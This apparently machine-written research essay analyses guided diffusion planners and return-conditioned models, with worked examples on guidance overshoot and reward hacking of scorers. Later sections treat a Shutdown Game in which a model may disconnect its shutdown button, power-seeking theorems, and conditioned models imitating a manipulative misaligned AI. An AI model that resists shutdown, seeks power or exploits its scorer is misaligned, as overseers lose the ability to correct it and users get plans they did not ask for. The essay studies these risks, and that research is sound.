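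For example, this could affect a planner trained on a log of running robots. Suppose speeds average 2 metres per second in half the runs and 4 in the other half, with a standard deviation of 1 in each half. Conditioning on the fast half gives speeds centred on 4. If guidance worked exactly as its formula describes, the most common speed would be about 4.3 at w = 3, 4.7 at w = 11 and 5.5 at w = 101. Only about 7% of the fast runs reached 5.5. The user asked for a run from the fast half, but strong guidance favours runs that are very unlikely to have come from the slow half.

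The noise predictions can also be wrong. Ki, Oh and colleagues (2025) warn in *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that classifier-free guidance often gives unreliable plans when the requested condition differs from those in the training data, as when a user requests a return higher than any in that data.

### Guidance that misses its own target

Guidance can go too far even when the scorer is perfect. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) prove this in *Are we really tilting?* for a simple case, where the base distribution is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ, and the reward is −(x − a)², which is highest at x = a. Guidance is supposed to sample from the reward-tilted distribution, where λ is the strength of the tilt.

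To hit that target exactly, each denoising step must follow the gradient of

log E[ exp(λ × reward of the finished sample) | current noisy sample ]

The average E is over every finished sample the noisy sample could become, which usually takes too much computation. Practical methods draw k possible finished samples and average over those, often with a small k. With k = 1, the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves λ times the reward of the single sample.

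The cancellation changes the result. Write x for λσ. Exact tilting moves the mean a fraction 2x/(1 + 2x) of the way from μ to a, and divides the variance by 1 + 2x. In the limit of many small denoising steps, one-sample guidance moves the mean by the fraction

√(πx) · e^(−x) · erfi(√x)

and multiplies the variance by e^(−2x). Here erfi is a standard mathematical function, with erfi(1) ≈ 1.65. At x = 1, the mean therefore moves by 1.77 × 0.368 × 1.65 = 1.08, or 108% of the way to the reward's peak, instead of 67%. The variance falls to 14% of its original value instead of 33%.

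| λσ | Mean moves, exact | Mean moves, one sample | Variance left, exact | Variance left, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 19% | 83% | 82% |
| 1 | 67% | 108% | 33% | 14% |
| 3 | 86% | 126% | 14% | 0.2% |

Weak guidance is nearly right, but strong guidance overshoots the peak and produces almost identical samples.

You can't detect this problem from the average reward alone. Suppose the base distribution has mean 0 and variance 1, the reward peaks at 3, and λ is 1. Exact tilting gives samples centred on 2 with an average reward of −1.33. One-sample guidance gives samples centred on 3.2 with a higher average reward of −0.19, but fewer than one in a thousand samples from the base distribution exceed 3.2. Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward hacking, because the samples gain reward by moving further from the data than the target distribution allows.

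Diffuser has a closely related bias. *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* (Lee and Choi, 2025) points out that a return predictor trained on squared error learns the average return of the finished plans a noisy plan might become. If a half-finished plan is equally likely to end with a return of 0 or 10, the predictor learns 5. Exact tilting at strength 1 needs log(½e⁰ + ½e¹⁰), or about 9.3. The one-sample guide, averaged over its random draws, also follows the gradient of the average reward. Even a perfectly trained Diffuser predictor should therefore bias plans in much the same way, although Diffuser takes far fewer and larger denoising steps than the theory assumes.

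Lee and Choi also prove that, for some noisy plans, the gap between the exact gradient and the learned one is at least proportional to √d, where d is the number of values in the plan. Long plans for robots with many joints are therefore the most vulnerable to this error.

### More samples or less guidance

Drawing more samples helps only slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that results with k samples differ from one-sample results by at most a constant times √(log k). Increasing k from a thousand to a million raises that limit by only 41%, so removing a large error could take an exponential number of samples.

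Their remedy, reward damping, costs almost nothing. It replaces the constant λ with

λ(t) = λ / (1 + 2λ v(t))

where v(t) is the variance of the finished samples that the current noisy sample could still become. With λ and the base variance both equal to 1, the strength starts at 1/3, reaches 1/2 halfway through and ends at 1. Guidance is gentle early on, when later steps can still do much of the work, and reaches full strength only when the outcome is almost settled.

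Choosing a smaller constant λ doesn't work as well. In the same example, a constant λ of 0.44 moves the mean the correct 67% of the way but leaves 41% of the variance instead of 33%.

Damping is exact only for a Gaussian base with equal variance in every direction and this quadratic reward. Otherwise, the user has to tune the assumed variance. In tests on FLUX.1, a large image generator, one reward was the brightness inside a circle minus the brightness outside it. Ordinary guidance raised the reward by removing the welder who was supposed to be in the picture, while damped guidance reached a high reward and kept the welder. Across these image tests, damping reduced reward hacking at least as well as drawing eight samples per step.

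### When the better plan is far away

Guidance can also do too little. Suppose half of all plans pass left of a building and half pass right, and every plan on the left receives a penalty R. Under exact tilting, a plan passes right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λR)), or 99.3% when λR is 5. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that with guidance based on any fixed number of samples, plans still pass right only half the time. The penalty is the same everywhere on the left, so its gradient there is zero and doesn't push plans to the right.

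A reward that changes gradually doesn't fully solve this. A half-finished plan on the left will usually finish on the left, so the samples used to guide it contain almost no information about plans on the right. The random noise a plan starts from therefore largely determines which group it ends up in.

Best-of-n sampling helps because it starts from several noise patterns. With n plans, the chance of going right is 1 − 2^(−n), or 97% for five plans. But sampling more plans also gives the scorer more chances to make a serious mistake. Suppose one plan in a thousand passes through a wall and the scorer rates such plans above all others. The planner picks one of these plans 1% of the time when n is 10, 39% when n is 500 and 99% when n is 5,000.

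Ki and colleagues observed this trade-off in a large simulated maze. With one candidate, the planner often missed the good plans. With 500 or 5,000, it tended to choose plans that were unlike the training data and had estimated values that were too high. Best-of-n doesn't use the scorer's gradient, so avoiding gradients is not enough to prevent exploitation.

An alternative called Prior Guidance leaves the diffusion model unchanged and learns which starting noise leads to high-value plans. A penalty keeps the learned noise close to the original noise distribution. Prior Guidance matched or beat best-of-n on four standard sets of tasks while generating only one plan per decision.

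### Checking whether a plan is possible

A planner could also test a plan before using it. In *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2023) propose a measure called the restoration gap. The program adds noise to a finished plan, removes the noise with the diffusion model, and measures how far the restored plan is from the original, averaging the distance over repeated runs. A plan made of familiar movements should come back nearly unchanged, but the model is likely to restore a plan that passes through a wall as something else.

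In a large maze, Diffuser's plans that crossed walls had larger gaps than its other plans. A program could therefore reject any plan whose gap exceeds a threshold. The gap can be computed from the trained diffusion model without a map of the walls.

To improve plans as well as reject them, Lee, Kim and Choi trained another network to predict the gap and used its gradient to steer plans towards smaller gaps. But guidance could exploit errors in this network too. They added a penalty for cases where the predicted gap depends heavily on a few isolated steps, because a large gap should reflect a sequence of steps.

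Lee and Choi's method needs no extra network. After each guided step, their program estimates the finished plan and finds the logged trajectories closest to it. It adds the current level of noise to those trajectories, finds the main directions in which they vary, and removes any part of the plan that lies outside those directions. This limits how far an error in the scorer can push the plan away from the logged trajectories.

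These checks can't tell whether a possible plan is a good one. The boat in Coast Runners followed a perfectly feasible path in circles.

### Guidance strength on simulated robots

*VaLoP* (Kim, 2026) measured how often guided robots succeeded at different guidance strengths. The experiments used two existing robot-control models that generate short sequences of actions by removing noise. A critic, a network that estimates future reward, guided the models in five ways.

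On RoboCasa, a set of kitchen tasks, the model succeeded 44.6% of the time without guidance. The five guidance methods succeeded between 42.7% and 47.4% of the time across an eightfold range of strengths. On the Goal tasks from LIBERO, another task set, the success rate was 76.4% without guidance and between 74.8% and 81.8% with it, across a sixteenfold range of strengths. One method did worse than the unguided model at the highest strength on RoboCasa, but no method's success rate dropped sharply.

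Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, since each LIBERO figure comes from 500 attempts and each RoboCasa figure from 900. The main result for each method also uses whichever guidance strength did best on the same tasks, which somewhat overstates the benefit of guidance. Even so, the measurements don't show the steep decline that a badly exploited critic would cause.

The design of the critic may explain this. It combined ten networks and subtracted half the standard deviation of their estimates, so an action that only a few of them rated highly got a lower score. Kim also trained it on attempts by the unguided model, so its training data included the kinds of action it would later score. The program also capped the size of each guidance step, but the cap rarely took effect for most of the methods.

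These results and the earlier ones for CFGRL and Diffuser suggest that the safe range depends on the task, the scale of the returns and the scorer. None of the experiments used a deliberately flawed reward, so they measure exploitation of prediction errors rather than specification gaming.

### What image models add

Image generators provide clearer examples of exploitation because researchers can guide with one score and check several others. In Kim's tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an existing guidance method raised a score for matching the text prompt from 28.8 to 34.4 but lowered an aesthetic score from 5.35 to 4.88 and a human preference score from 0.99 to 0.69. Kim's method, which estimates the gradient more accurately, raised the text score further, to 36.0, and lowered the other two less, to 5.00 and 0.94. Some of the damage from guidance therefore seems to come from inaccurate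 gradient estimates rather than from pursuing a high score.

Kim also explains that the gradient is least accurate early in denoising. At that stage, a noisy sample could still become many different things, and the errors of the usual methods grow with that uncertainty. The sample's overall structure also takes shape then, which for a planner could mean the choice between routes.

Training an image model on a reward produces similar problems. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise image models' scores for including the requested objects in the right arrangement. Models trained on that score alone often omitted or simplified the background.

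A KL penalty delayed hacking by slowing the rise in reward, but it didn't prevent it. Runs with and without the penalty showed similar hacking when they reached similar rewards. Adding a second reward, based on human preferences, made hacking milder and delayed it, but long enough training could still bring it back. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend stopping training early.

These results only partly apply to planning. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) considers reward models for images more open to hacking than those for language. An image is finished once the model has generated it, whereas a planner that keeps replanning can correct a bad plan before completing it. But the planner also uses the scorer again for every new plan, and one bad action can be enough to cause harm. The bias that Dandapanthula and Boffi describe comes from how guidance approximates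 its target rather than from anything specific to images, but they tested it only on images and simple artificial distributions.

### When a guided planner becomes a maximizer

The tilting formula gives a rough answer for any two plans. If A is the more common plan and B has the higher predicted return, then

log odds of B over A = log( p(B) / p(A) ) + w ( J(B) − J(A) )

The planner usually picks the common plan, A, while w times the difference in score is smaller than log(p(A)/p(B)), and the higher-scoring plan, B, once it is larger. If B is a millionth as likely as A, the crossover is at 13.8. At w = 1, the scorer has to rate B nearly 14 points higher than A. At w = 10, an error of 1.4 points is enough. The same planner can therefore imitate the logged behavior when plans have similar scores and maximize the score when their scores are far apart.

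Practical guidance can come close to maximization at a lower strength than the formula suggests, perhaps even when a user picks a moderate setting. In the Gaussian example, one-sample guidance with λσ = 1 narrows the distribution as much as exact tilting would at 3.2 times the strength. With λσ = 3, exact tilting would need 67 times the strength to match it.

Guidance usually maximizes the score only within one group of similar plans, because it seldom moves a plan to a distant group. Generating many guided plans and keeping the highest-scoring one removes much of this limit. The planner then searches both widely and locally, like a conventional optimizer, but it can still choose only from plans the guided model generates.

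A developer can look for this change by raising w gradually and comparing the predicted return with the achieved return. If the predicted return keeps rising while the achieved return stalls or falls, the planner is exploiting the scorer's errors. This test works only if the developer can measure the achieved return, and it won't reveal a flaw in the reward itself.

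## Are return-conditioned planners goal-directed?

A planner that usually gets a high score may be pursuing that score or repeating habits that happen to earn it. The two look the same until the goal or the environment changes. Suppose a delivery robot always takes the left corridor to the kitchen. If it is goal-directed, it will go to the office when sent there instead, and it will take the right corridor when the left one is locked. If the kitchen moves to another room, a goal-directed robot will go to the new kitchen, while a robot with only a habit will go to the old one.

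Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran tests of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, which steered an agent through small mazes drawn as text. Rotating or mirroring a maze did not significantly change the agent's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. The goal explains why the agent fetched the key when there was a door, but something more like a habit explains why it went for the key when there was none.

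Failing such a test is weak evidence that an agent isn't goal-directed. The agent made more mistakes in larger and more cluttered mazes, probably because those mazes were harder and not because it was less goal-directed in them.

### A measure based on prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. An observer picks a utility function, which scores outcomes, and imagines a policy that takes each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). With β = 0 this policy acts at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect play. It is the most random policy that achieves a given expected utility, so it adds no assumptions beyond the goal and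 a level of skill. For a single decision with n possible actions,

MEG = max over β of E[ log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ]

where π_β is the imagined policy and E averages over what the system really does. MEG is therefore how much better the goal predicts the system than a blind guess does. Over several decisions, the terms add up.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and runs towards it 80% of the time. With the best-fitting β, the model also predicts 80%, which gives an average log-probability of 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A blind guess gives log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. It would be 0.69 if the mouse always ran to the cheese and 0 if it moved at random. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues found that MEG fell as policies became more random. It also fell when they made the goal easier to reach, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence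 of a goal.

Researchers do not appear to have measured MEG for decision transformers or diffusion planners, but it is easy to calculate for some of the earlier small examples. When two equally common actions succeed 90% and 10% of the time, the success-conditioned policy picks the better one 90% of the time and has a MEG of 0.37 for success, compared with 0.69 for a maximizer. When the actions succeed 50.5% and 49.5% of the time, the maximizer still has a MEG of 0.69, but the conditioned policy's drops to 0.00005.

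The result depends on which goal the observer tests for. Suppose one door returns 2 and another returns 9, and a user requests each return half the time. A decision transformer that complies opens each door equally often. Its MEG is 0 if the utility is the return, but 0.69 if the utility is a match between return and request. A maximizer that ignores the request has a MEG of 0.69 for the return and 0 for the match. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues advise including the instruction among the variables the utility can depend on.

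MEG alone doesn't separate goals from habits. If nine in ten logged players take the better action because a coach told them to, a network that copies them has a MEG of 0.37 even though it has no information about success. To tell whether the network is following a habit, someone has to change which action succeeds and check whether its choice changes. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That may be right as philosophy, but researchers can still compare two planners in the same game on the same utility.

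### How the planners do

A decision transformer takes its target return as an input, but it often responds poorly when that target changes, as Yang and Zhang found on HalfCheetah. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) likewise reports that the original design fails to align the achieved return with the target. In *decision transformer interpretability*, Joseph Bloom set the target return to 0.3 for a model in a small grid world, and the return it achieved tended to be closer to 0.8.

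When a model does respond to the requested return, the request can work as a new goal. Yang and Zhang made their own model, Q-Align DT, run at specified speeds by changing only the requested return, without training it on that task. Diffuser's maze planner also handled moved goals without retraining. A standard reward maximizer has no input for specifying a new goal. Its reward shapes the policy only during training, so a new target requires more training. The trained maximizer is therefore the least goal-directed of the three if they are judged only by how they respond to a new target.

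A return-conditioned planner can learn to recover from setbacks, but only from recoveries in its training log. Suppose 100 logged robots found a door locked. Ninety waited, and 9 of them eventually reached the goal. Ten went round, and 9 of those reached it. A model conditioned on success goes round half the time, up from a tenth in the log, because half of the successful robots went round. A reward maximizer that met locked doors in training always goes round. The conditioned model also tends to underestimate recoveries that take several good moves in a row, because of the predictor-policy incoherence that Douglas and colleagues describe.

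A diffusion planner replans at every step, which should help. But if its input doesn't show a new lock, the lock poses the same problem as a new wall in Diffuser's maze.

A reward maximizer can also fail when a goal and a habit conflict. In one example of goal misgeneralization, a CoinRun agent ran past the moved coin to the end of the level, so "go right" predicted its behaviour better than "get the coin". A success-conditioned policy is partly habitual by construction, because Bayes' formula multiplies how often an action was previously taken by its success rate. In a guided diffusion planner, the guidance strength sets the balance between habit and goal.

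### The Shutdown Game

The habit in that mixture could be useful if it is a habit of not resisting people, as Raymond Douglas (2024) argues in *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible*. "Corrigible" means open to correction and shutdown. In the Shutdown Game, Player 1 plays an Atari game for points. Player 2, a supervisor, can press a button that stops Player 1 and sets the score to zero, and does so in 1% of games. Player 1 can disconnect the button at any time without penalty.

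The best policy is to disconnect the shutdown button immediately, and ordinary reinforcement learning would eventually learn to do this. A decision transformer instead predicts what successful players do. If players in the log rarely disconnected the button, then successful players rarely did either, so the decision transformer can learn to play well without learning to resist shutdown.

The advantage survives a much more serious threat. Suppose 1% of recorded players disconnect the button, and doing so raises their chance of success from 50% to 99%. Among successful players, the share who disconnected it is

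(0.01 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.50) = 2%

A maximizer disconnects it every time. The conditioned model's restraint lowers its success rate to 51% of games, compared with 99% for the maximizer. In Douglas's original game, where shutdown is rare, restraint barely lowers the success rate.

Readers of the post raised the possibility of requesting a much higher score. If players can reach a score only by disconnecting the button, every run that reaches it includes a disconnection. In every case in the table, 1% of recorded players disconnect the button.

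| Case | Chance that the conditioned model disconnects |
|---|---|
| Shutdown in 1% of games, as in the original | 1.01% |
| Disconnecting raises success from 50% to 99% | 2% |
| The same, with a guidance weight of 10 | 90% |
| 10% of those who disconnect reach the requested score, and 0.1% of the others | 50% |
| Only those who disconnect reach the requested score | 100% |

The reader who raised this was thinking of scores above any in the log, where the answer depends on how the network generalizes. Douglas doubted that a model would disconnect the button merely because it could predict that doing so helps. In Douglas's counterexample, 99% of players slap a button that has a 1% chance of destroying them, and players win equally often whether they slap it or not. A conditioned model would slap it too, since nearly all winners did. The reader still thought a model could in principle infer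 that a very high score requires disconnecting the button, and Douglas was unsure how models generalize beyond their data.

Small chances can also add up. A model with a 1% chance of disconnecting the button at each of 100 steps disconnects it at least once in 63% of games, and once is enough. A perfect model of players who disconnect it in 1% of games would have only about a 0.01% chance at each step, but a network with small errors might have a higher one. Douglas suggests lowering the temperature, which makes likely actions more likely and rare ones rarer. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities before rescaling them, so 1% per step becomes 0.01%, and the chance over 100 steps falls to about 1%. This would also suppress useful actions that are rare in the log.

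Douglas adds that the result would probably not hold if the supervisor had to take two actions in a row to shut the player down, presumably because few players succeed after the first action without resisting. Suppose 1% of players in this situation disconnect the button, and the supervisor shuts down 99% of the rest. The players who disconnect it then make up about half of those who succeed, so the model disconnects it about half the time. The model therefore doesn't resist a shutdown that is rare and comes without warning, but it may resist one that it can predict.

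### Do systems that are easy to redirect seek power?

Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so one might expect any system that can pursue many goals to resist shutdown under most of them. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove a result of this kind in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, without assuming that the system is a maximizer.

Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and suppose a setting, such as a utility function, directs the system. The system is n-retargetable from A to B if every setting that makes it favour A has n reshuffled versions that make it favour B, and no two of the settings that make it favour A share any of these n versions. Then, among all the reshuffled versions of any setting, at least n times as many make the system favour B as make it favour A.

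Their example is Pac-Man, who can let a ghost eat him or stay alive and reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death has the highest value in two of them and a fruit does in the other four, so a maximizer stays alive in twice as many cases as it dies. In the theorem, "power" roughly means moving to positions from which many different goals can be reached.

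Turner and Tadepalli prove the same tendency for systems that choose randomly in proportion to exp(utility), accept anything good enough, or even minimize utility. They also prove it for quantilizers, but only when the base distribution is uniform, which a log of real behaviour seldom is. The table gives Pac-Man's chance of survival when the model conditions on success and an outcome counts as a success with probability value/10. Each row covers two of the six orders.

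| Value of being eaten | Maximizer | Conditioned, each outcome in a third of the log | Conditioned, death in 98% of the log and each fruit in 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 33% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 100% | 67% | 2% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The conditioned model favours survival in four of the six orders with an even log, as the theorem predicts, but in only two with the uneven log, so the tendency reverses. An ambitious user can restore the tendency to favour survival. Requesting a value of exactly 10 makes the model survive whenever a fruit is worth 10, and a guidance weight of 7 raises the 2% in the middle row to 57%.

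The training data can also put some outcomes out of reach. Turner and Tadepalli note that DQN, an early form of Q-learning with deep networks, explores too poorly to leave the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge. Changing the rewards for items can't get it to other rooms, so it isn't retargetable in this sense. A conditioned model trained only on play in the first room is similarly limited. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms are more retargetable. Conditioned models are probably also more retargetable when trained on larger and more varied logs, which are the logs that make them useful.

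A user can redirect a model that takes a goal as input by changing that input, whereas a reward maximizer needs retraining. But requesting a different return does little to redirect a model, because it only changes how much of one fixed reward the model aims for. It cannot make the apple worth more than the cherry. A user can change which fruit the model pursues by giving it a goal location or, in Diffuser, a new return model.

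The theorem counts settings but doesn't predict which ones people will choose. Turner and Tadepalli note that it gives no cause for concern if the system's aims match its users' or if the system isn't retargetable. A system that doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions may still be unsafe. For example, people keep their options open and gather resources, so a model that learned from them may do so too.

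### Optimizing in advance or on the spot

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes two kinds of optimizer by when they optimize. A direct optimizer searches for the best answer to each new problem, as a chess program does when it explores possible moves. An amortized optimizer learns a function from problems to solutions in advance and then applies it. Training takes a lot of computation, but each later answer takes little, so the computation spent on training is spread out, or amortized, over many answers.

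Reward maximizers and return-conditioned models can fall in the same category under this distinction. Millidge counts Q-learning and policy-gradient methods as amortized, so a trained maximizer belongs with a decision transformer. Both repeat and generalize what they learned in training, and neither works out afresh how to get the most reward. The Trajectory Transformer searches when it acts, as does a diffusion planner that generates many plans and keeps the best. Guided diffusion is a hybrid because the network learns in advance what plans look like, and guidance improves each plan when the planner acts.

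Millidge argues that amortized systems are probably safer. Given unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer finds the best solution, even if it is unlike anything the system has done before, while an amortized one converges on an accurate model of its data. If unsafe behaviour is very unlikely in the data, more training should make the amortized system safer, and the main danger is that it generalizes wrongly. Dataset design then matters as well as reward design. This argument fits ordinary use of a decision transformer fairly well, but it fits a guided planner less well, because a user can make the planner search more intensively without changing the data.

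A single network can also combine the two kinds. Training an amortized system might produce a direct optimizer within it, because the most accurate way to predict good solutions to some problems may be to solve them. Millidge thought this would be hard for a network with a fixed number of layers and no way to loop or branch, but easier for one that can write notes and read them back. A transformer that generates a long plan step by step, or reasons in text before acting, has something like that ability.

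### Predicting agents

A model that can predict many kinds of agent need not share any of their aims. The laws of physics describe a person searching for food and a rock rolling downhill equally well. The simulator view of predictive models compares a network trained on text or trajectories to those laws, and the agents it imitates to the person. Bloom describes decision transformers this way because one network produces agents of different quality depending on the requested return.

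Viewing the network as a predictor explains why it can play badly on request, which a maximizer would have no reason to do. But this view is weak as a safety argument, because if the network predicts a thief's actions and a program carries them out, the theft still happens.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* develops this into a worry about ambitious requests. Conditioning makes a model infer what could have produced the thing requested. An exceptionally strong game of chess would most likely have come from exceptional human players in 1990, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, if someone asks a powerful model for a complete solution to the alignment problem, dated next year, the model may infer that a misaligned AI wrote it to manipulate its readers, since human researchers are unlikely to produce one so quickly. The model may then predict what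 such an AI would write.

To illustrate how the balance shifts, suppose that a model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to such an AI existing, and that the AI would always produce the requested result.

| Chance that people produce the result | Chance that the model predicts the misaligned AI |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 99% |

A model that imitates a malign superintelligence can be dangerous even if it isn't superintelligent itself, just as a person doing their best to act like one would be a poor source of advice. The training data doesn't have to contain such an AI, as long as the model can work out that one might exist.

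The paper discusses several remedies, such as conditioning the model on a report that a disaster has destroyed the world's chip factories, which would make a powerful AI less likely. But users can condition only on observations, and an AI that already existed could fake those. Splitting a project into many short tasks makes each request more plausible, but feeding one answer into the next makes the whole sequence implausible again. The paper still considers conditioning the safest known way to get work at or slightly above human level from large language models.

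This argument applies only to models trained on broad data about the world, because a decision transformer's Atari data contains nothing about misaligned AI. A simpler version of the problem can still affect narrow models. If a log mixes human play with play by reinforcement learning agents, and only the agents reached the highest scores, conditioning on those scores tells the model to imitate the agents, including their exploits.

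### Three places for a goal

The "goal" of a conditioned planner can therefore mean three things. It can be the target the user puts in the prompt, such as a return of 100. It can be a goal held by the people or programs whose behavior was logged. Or it can be an aim that the network itself might have learned and would pursue regardless of the prompt.

The first two can differ. Suppose 60% of the players in a log collect gems because they like them, and the gems don't affect the score. Then 60% of the winners collected gems, and a model conditioned on winning collects them in 60% of its games, even though nobody requested gems and the network doesn't have to assign them any value. Removing the gem collectors from the log would stop the model from collecting gems, but changing the requested score would not.

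An aim in the network, by contrast, would persist across requests and across the styles of different players, and the network would find new ways to pursue it in situations the log doesn't cover. Behaviour alone may not reveal such an aim, because a network could behave well on every test while pursuing something else. This is one reason to examine the network's internal workings.

### Looking inside

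Bloom has done some of the most direct work on decision transformers. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* introduces MemoryDT, a three-layer decision transformer that imitates a reinforcement learning agent. The agent sees an object, then has to go to a matching object in one of two places. The training log contains two versions of this agent, one of which acts much more randomly than the other. Because MemoryDT imitates a goal-directed agent, it is a convenient place to look for the difference between having a goal and imitating one. A follow-up, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, found that the network's internal representation of its inputs has extensive structure reflecting properties of the game. That is evidence of knowledge about the environment, which both a planner and a good imitator would need.

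Spies, Edwards and colleagues found in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* that other transformers, trained on mazes, form and use internal models of the maze. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) studied transformers trained to learn new tasks from experience in their input, without changing their weights. These transformers built representations of each environment's structure and retrieved stored memories when making decisions.

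Arghal and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to look for both maps and plans in GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity as it moved through the mazes. The probes recovered a rough map, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and several of the agent's upcoming moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. Its activity carried more information about the layout and later moves before it reasoned in text, and more about the next move afterwards. They also cite work by Lindsey and colleagues, among others, in which language models chose later words before writing the words leading up to them. Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues, whom they also cite, report similar findings in other kinds of network.

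A model trained to predict can therefore also do something like planning, and Millidge's doubts about search inside a fixed stack of layers do not rule this out. But GPT-OSS-20B was planning a route to a square that its prompt had named. Finding the goal's position in a network with a probe doesn't show that the network would still head for that square if the prompt named another. Researchers could test this in a small decision transformer by holding the weights fixed, varying the requested return and the recorded players separately, and checking whether any representation of an outcome keeps steering its actions across these changes. They do not appear to have done so yet.

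## Does the difference survive training on the system's own behaviour?

A model that learns only from a fixed log stays close to the behaviour in that log, which limits how well it can perform. Developers who want more can let the model act and then train it on the results:

1. The current policy makes a batch of attempts.
2. A person or a program records which ones succeeded.
3. The model learns to predict the actions in the successful attempts.
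4. The new model becomes the current policy, and the loop returns to step 1.

One round of conditioning can raise an action's probability only by a limited factor. But each round starts from the policy the last one produced, so after many rounds the policy can be very different from the behaviour in the original log.

### Where the loop ends

Douglas and colleagues prove that the loop converges to an optimal policy when the task has finitely many states, actions and steps, and each run ends in either success or failure. They also assume that the starting policy gives every action a nonzero probability in every state and that the model's predictions are exact.

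A task with a single decision shows how this happens. Each round multiplies an action's probability by its success rate, so after k rounds

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · Q(a)^k

Suppose 1% of the original runs contain an action that succeeds 99% of the time, and the alternative succeeds 50% of the time. Each round multiplies the odds of the rare action by 0.99/0.50, or 1.98. Its probability is 2% after one round and 55% after seven.

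In the harder version of the Shutdown Game, which has these odds, a model that rarely disconnects the button after one round would disconnect it in most games after seven. In the original version, where the supervisor shuts down only 1% of games, the same change would take about 460 rounds.

For a single decision, k rounds of retraining have the same effect as a guidance weight of k. With several decisions, retraining works better because each round measures the improved policy's success rates. In the three-card game, a guidance weight of 2 lowers the chance of starting with a diamond from 1/3 to 1/5. A second round of retraining raises it to 1/2 instead, because the model now always follows a diamond with two more and wins. The next three rounds raise it to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9.

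The loop maximizes whatever counts as success, which may not be what the user wants. In the earlier choice between a sure 5 and a gamble, a model conditioned on a return of 10 always gambles, so its new data contains only gambles. If each run instead counts as a success with probability equal to its return divided by 10, a second round of training raises the chance of the safe action from 83% to 96%.

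### A padlock and tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining on two small games. In the first, a player opens a padlock by flipping 15 switches to match a secret code. Ten switches have the same correct setting in every game, and the other five vary. The experts in the training data knew the whole code. A model trained on their games can learn the ten fixed settings but not the other five, yet it predicts that the lock will open after its own flips, as it did after the experts' flips.

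The researchers measured this delusion as the KL divergence between the model's predicted probability that the lock would open and the true probability. Training the model on its own games, with failed attempts marked as failures, made its predictions much more accurate, reducing the divergence from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's success rate at finding the code hardly changed, rising from 16.3% to 17.1%.

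In the second experiment, a small transformer learned from all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and then played against random opponents. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5. The researchers conditioned the model on winning, recorded 10,000 of its games, trained it on them and repeated the process.

| Model | Score when moving first, before retraining | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
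| Conditioned on winning | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| No requested result | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

After two rounds of retraining, the model played better without a requested result than the conditioned model had at the start, so winning had become part of its ordinary behaviour. The measured mismatch between the conditioned and unconditioned policies did not fall. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that the mismatch disappears in the limit.

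### When conditioning becomes a policy gradient

Developers can choose how long to train on one batch before collecting another. Russo shows that if they take only one gradient step per batch, the loop becomes REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. Let ρ(π) be the success rate of policy π, and let ℓ(π) be its loss in predicting the actions in successful runs of the current policy, π₀. At the moment when π equals π₀,

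−∇ℓ(π) = ∇ρ(π) / ρ(π₀)

The left side is the direction that reduces the imitation loss, and ∇ρ is the direction that raises the success rate fastest. The two directions are the same because training only on successful runs gives each successful run a weight of 1/ρ(π₀) and each failed run a weight of 0, while REINFORCE gives them weights of 1 and 0. If 1% of runs succeed, the imitation gradient is 100 times as long as ∇ρ, which a smaller step size can offset.

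Only the first gradient step on a batch follows the policy gradient exactly. If developers take many steps on the same batch, the model moves towards the success-conditioned version of the policy that collected the batch. So a conditioned model and a reward maximizer can have the same loss function and differ mainly in how often their training data changes.

Russo's results imply that an exact round never lowers the success rate, but he leaves open whether repeated rounds converge in general. Nothing in the loop forces exploration, so a useful action can disappear. For example, an action that appears in one of every 1,000 successful runs has a 61% chance of being absent from a batch of 500 successful runs. A model that estimates probabilities only by counting actions would then never take it again. This violates a condition of Douglas and colleagues' theorem, which requires every action to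 keep some probability.

### Relabelled goals and unstable policies

Upside-down reinforcement learning relabels runs that missed their target with the result they did achieve. This reduces the data needed but can stop the system from improving as it trains on its own runs.

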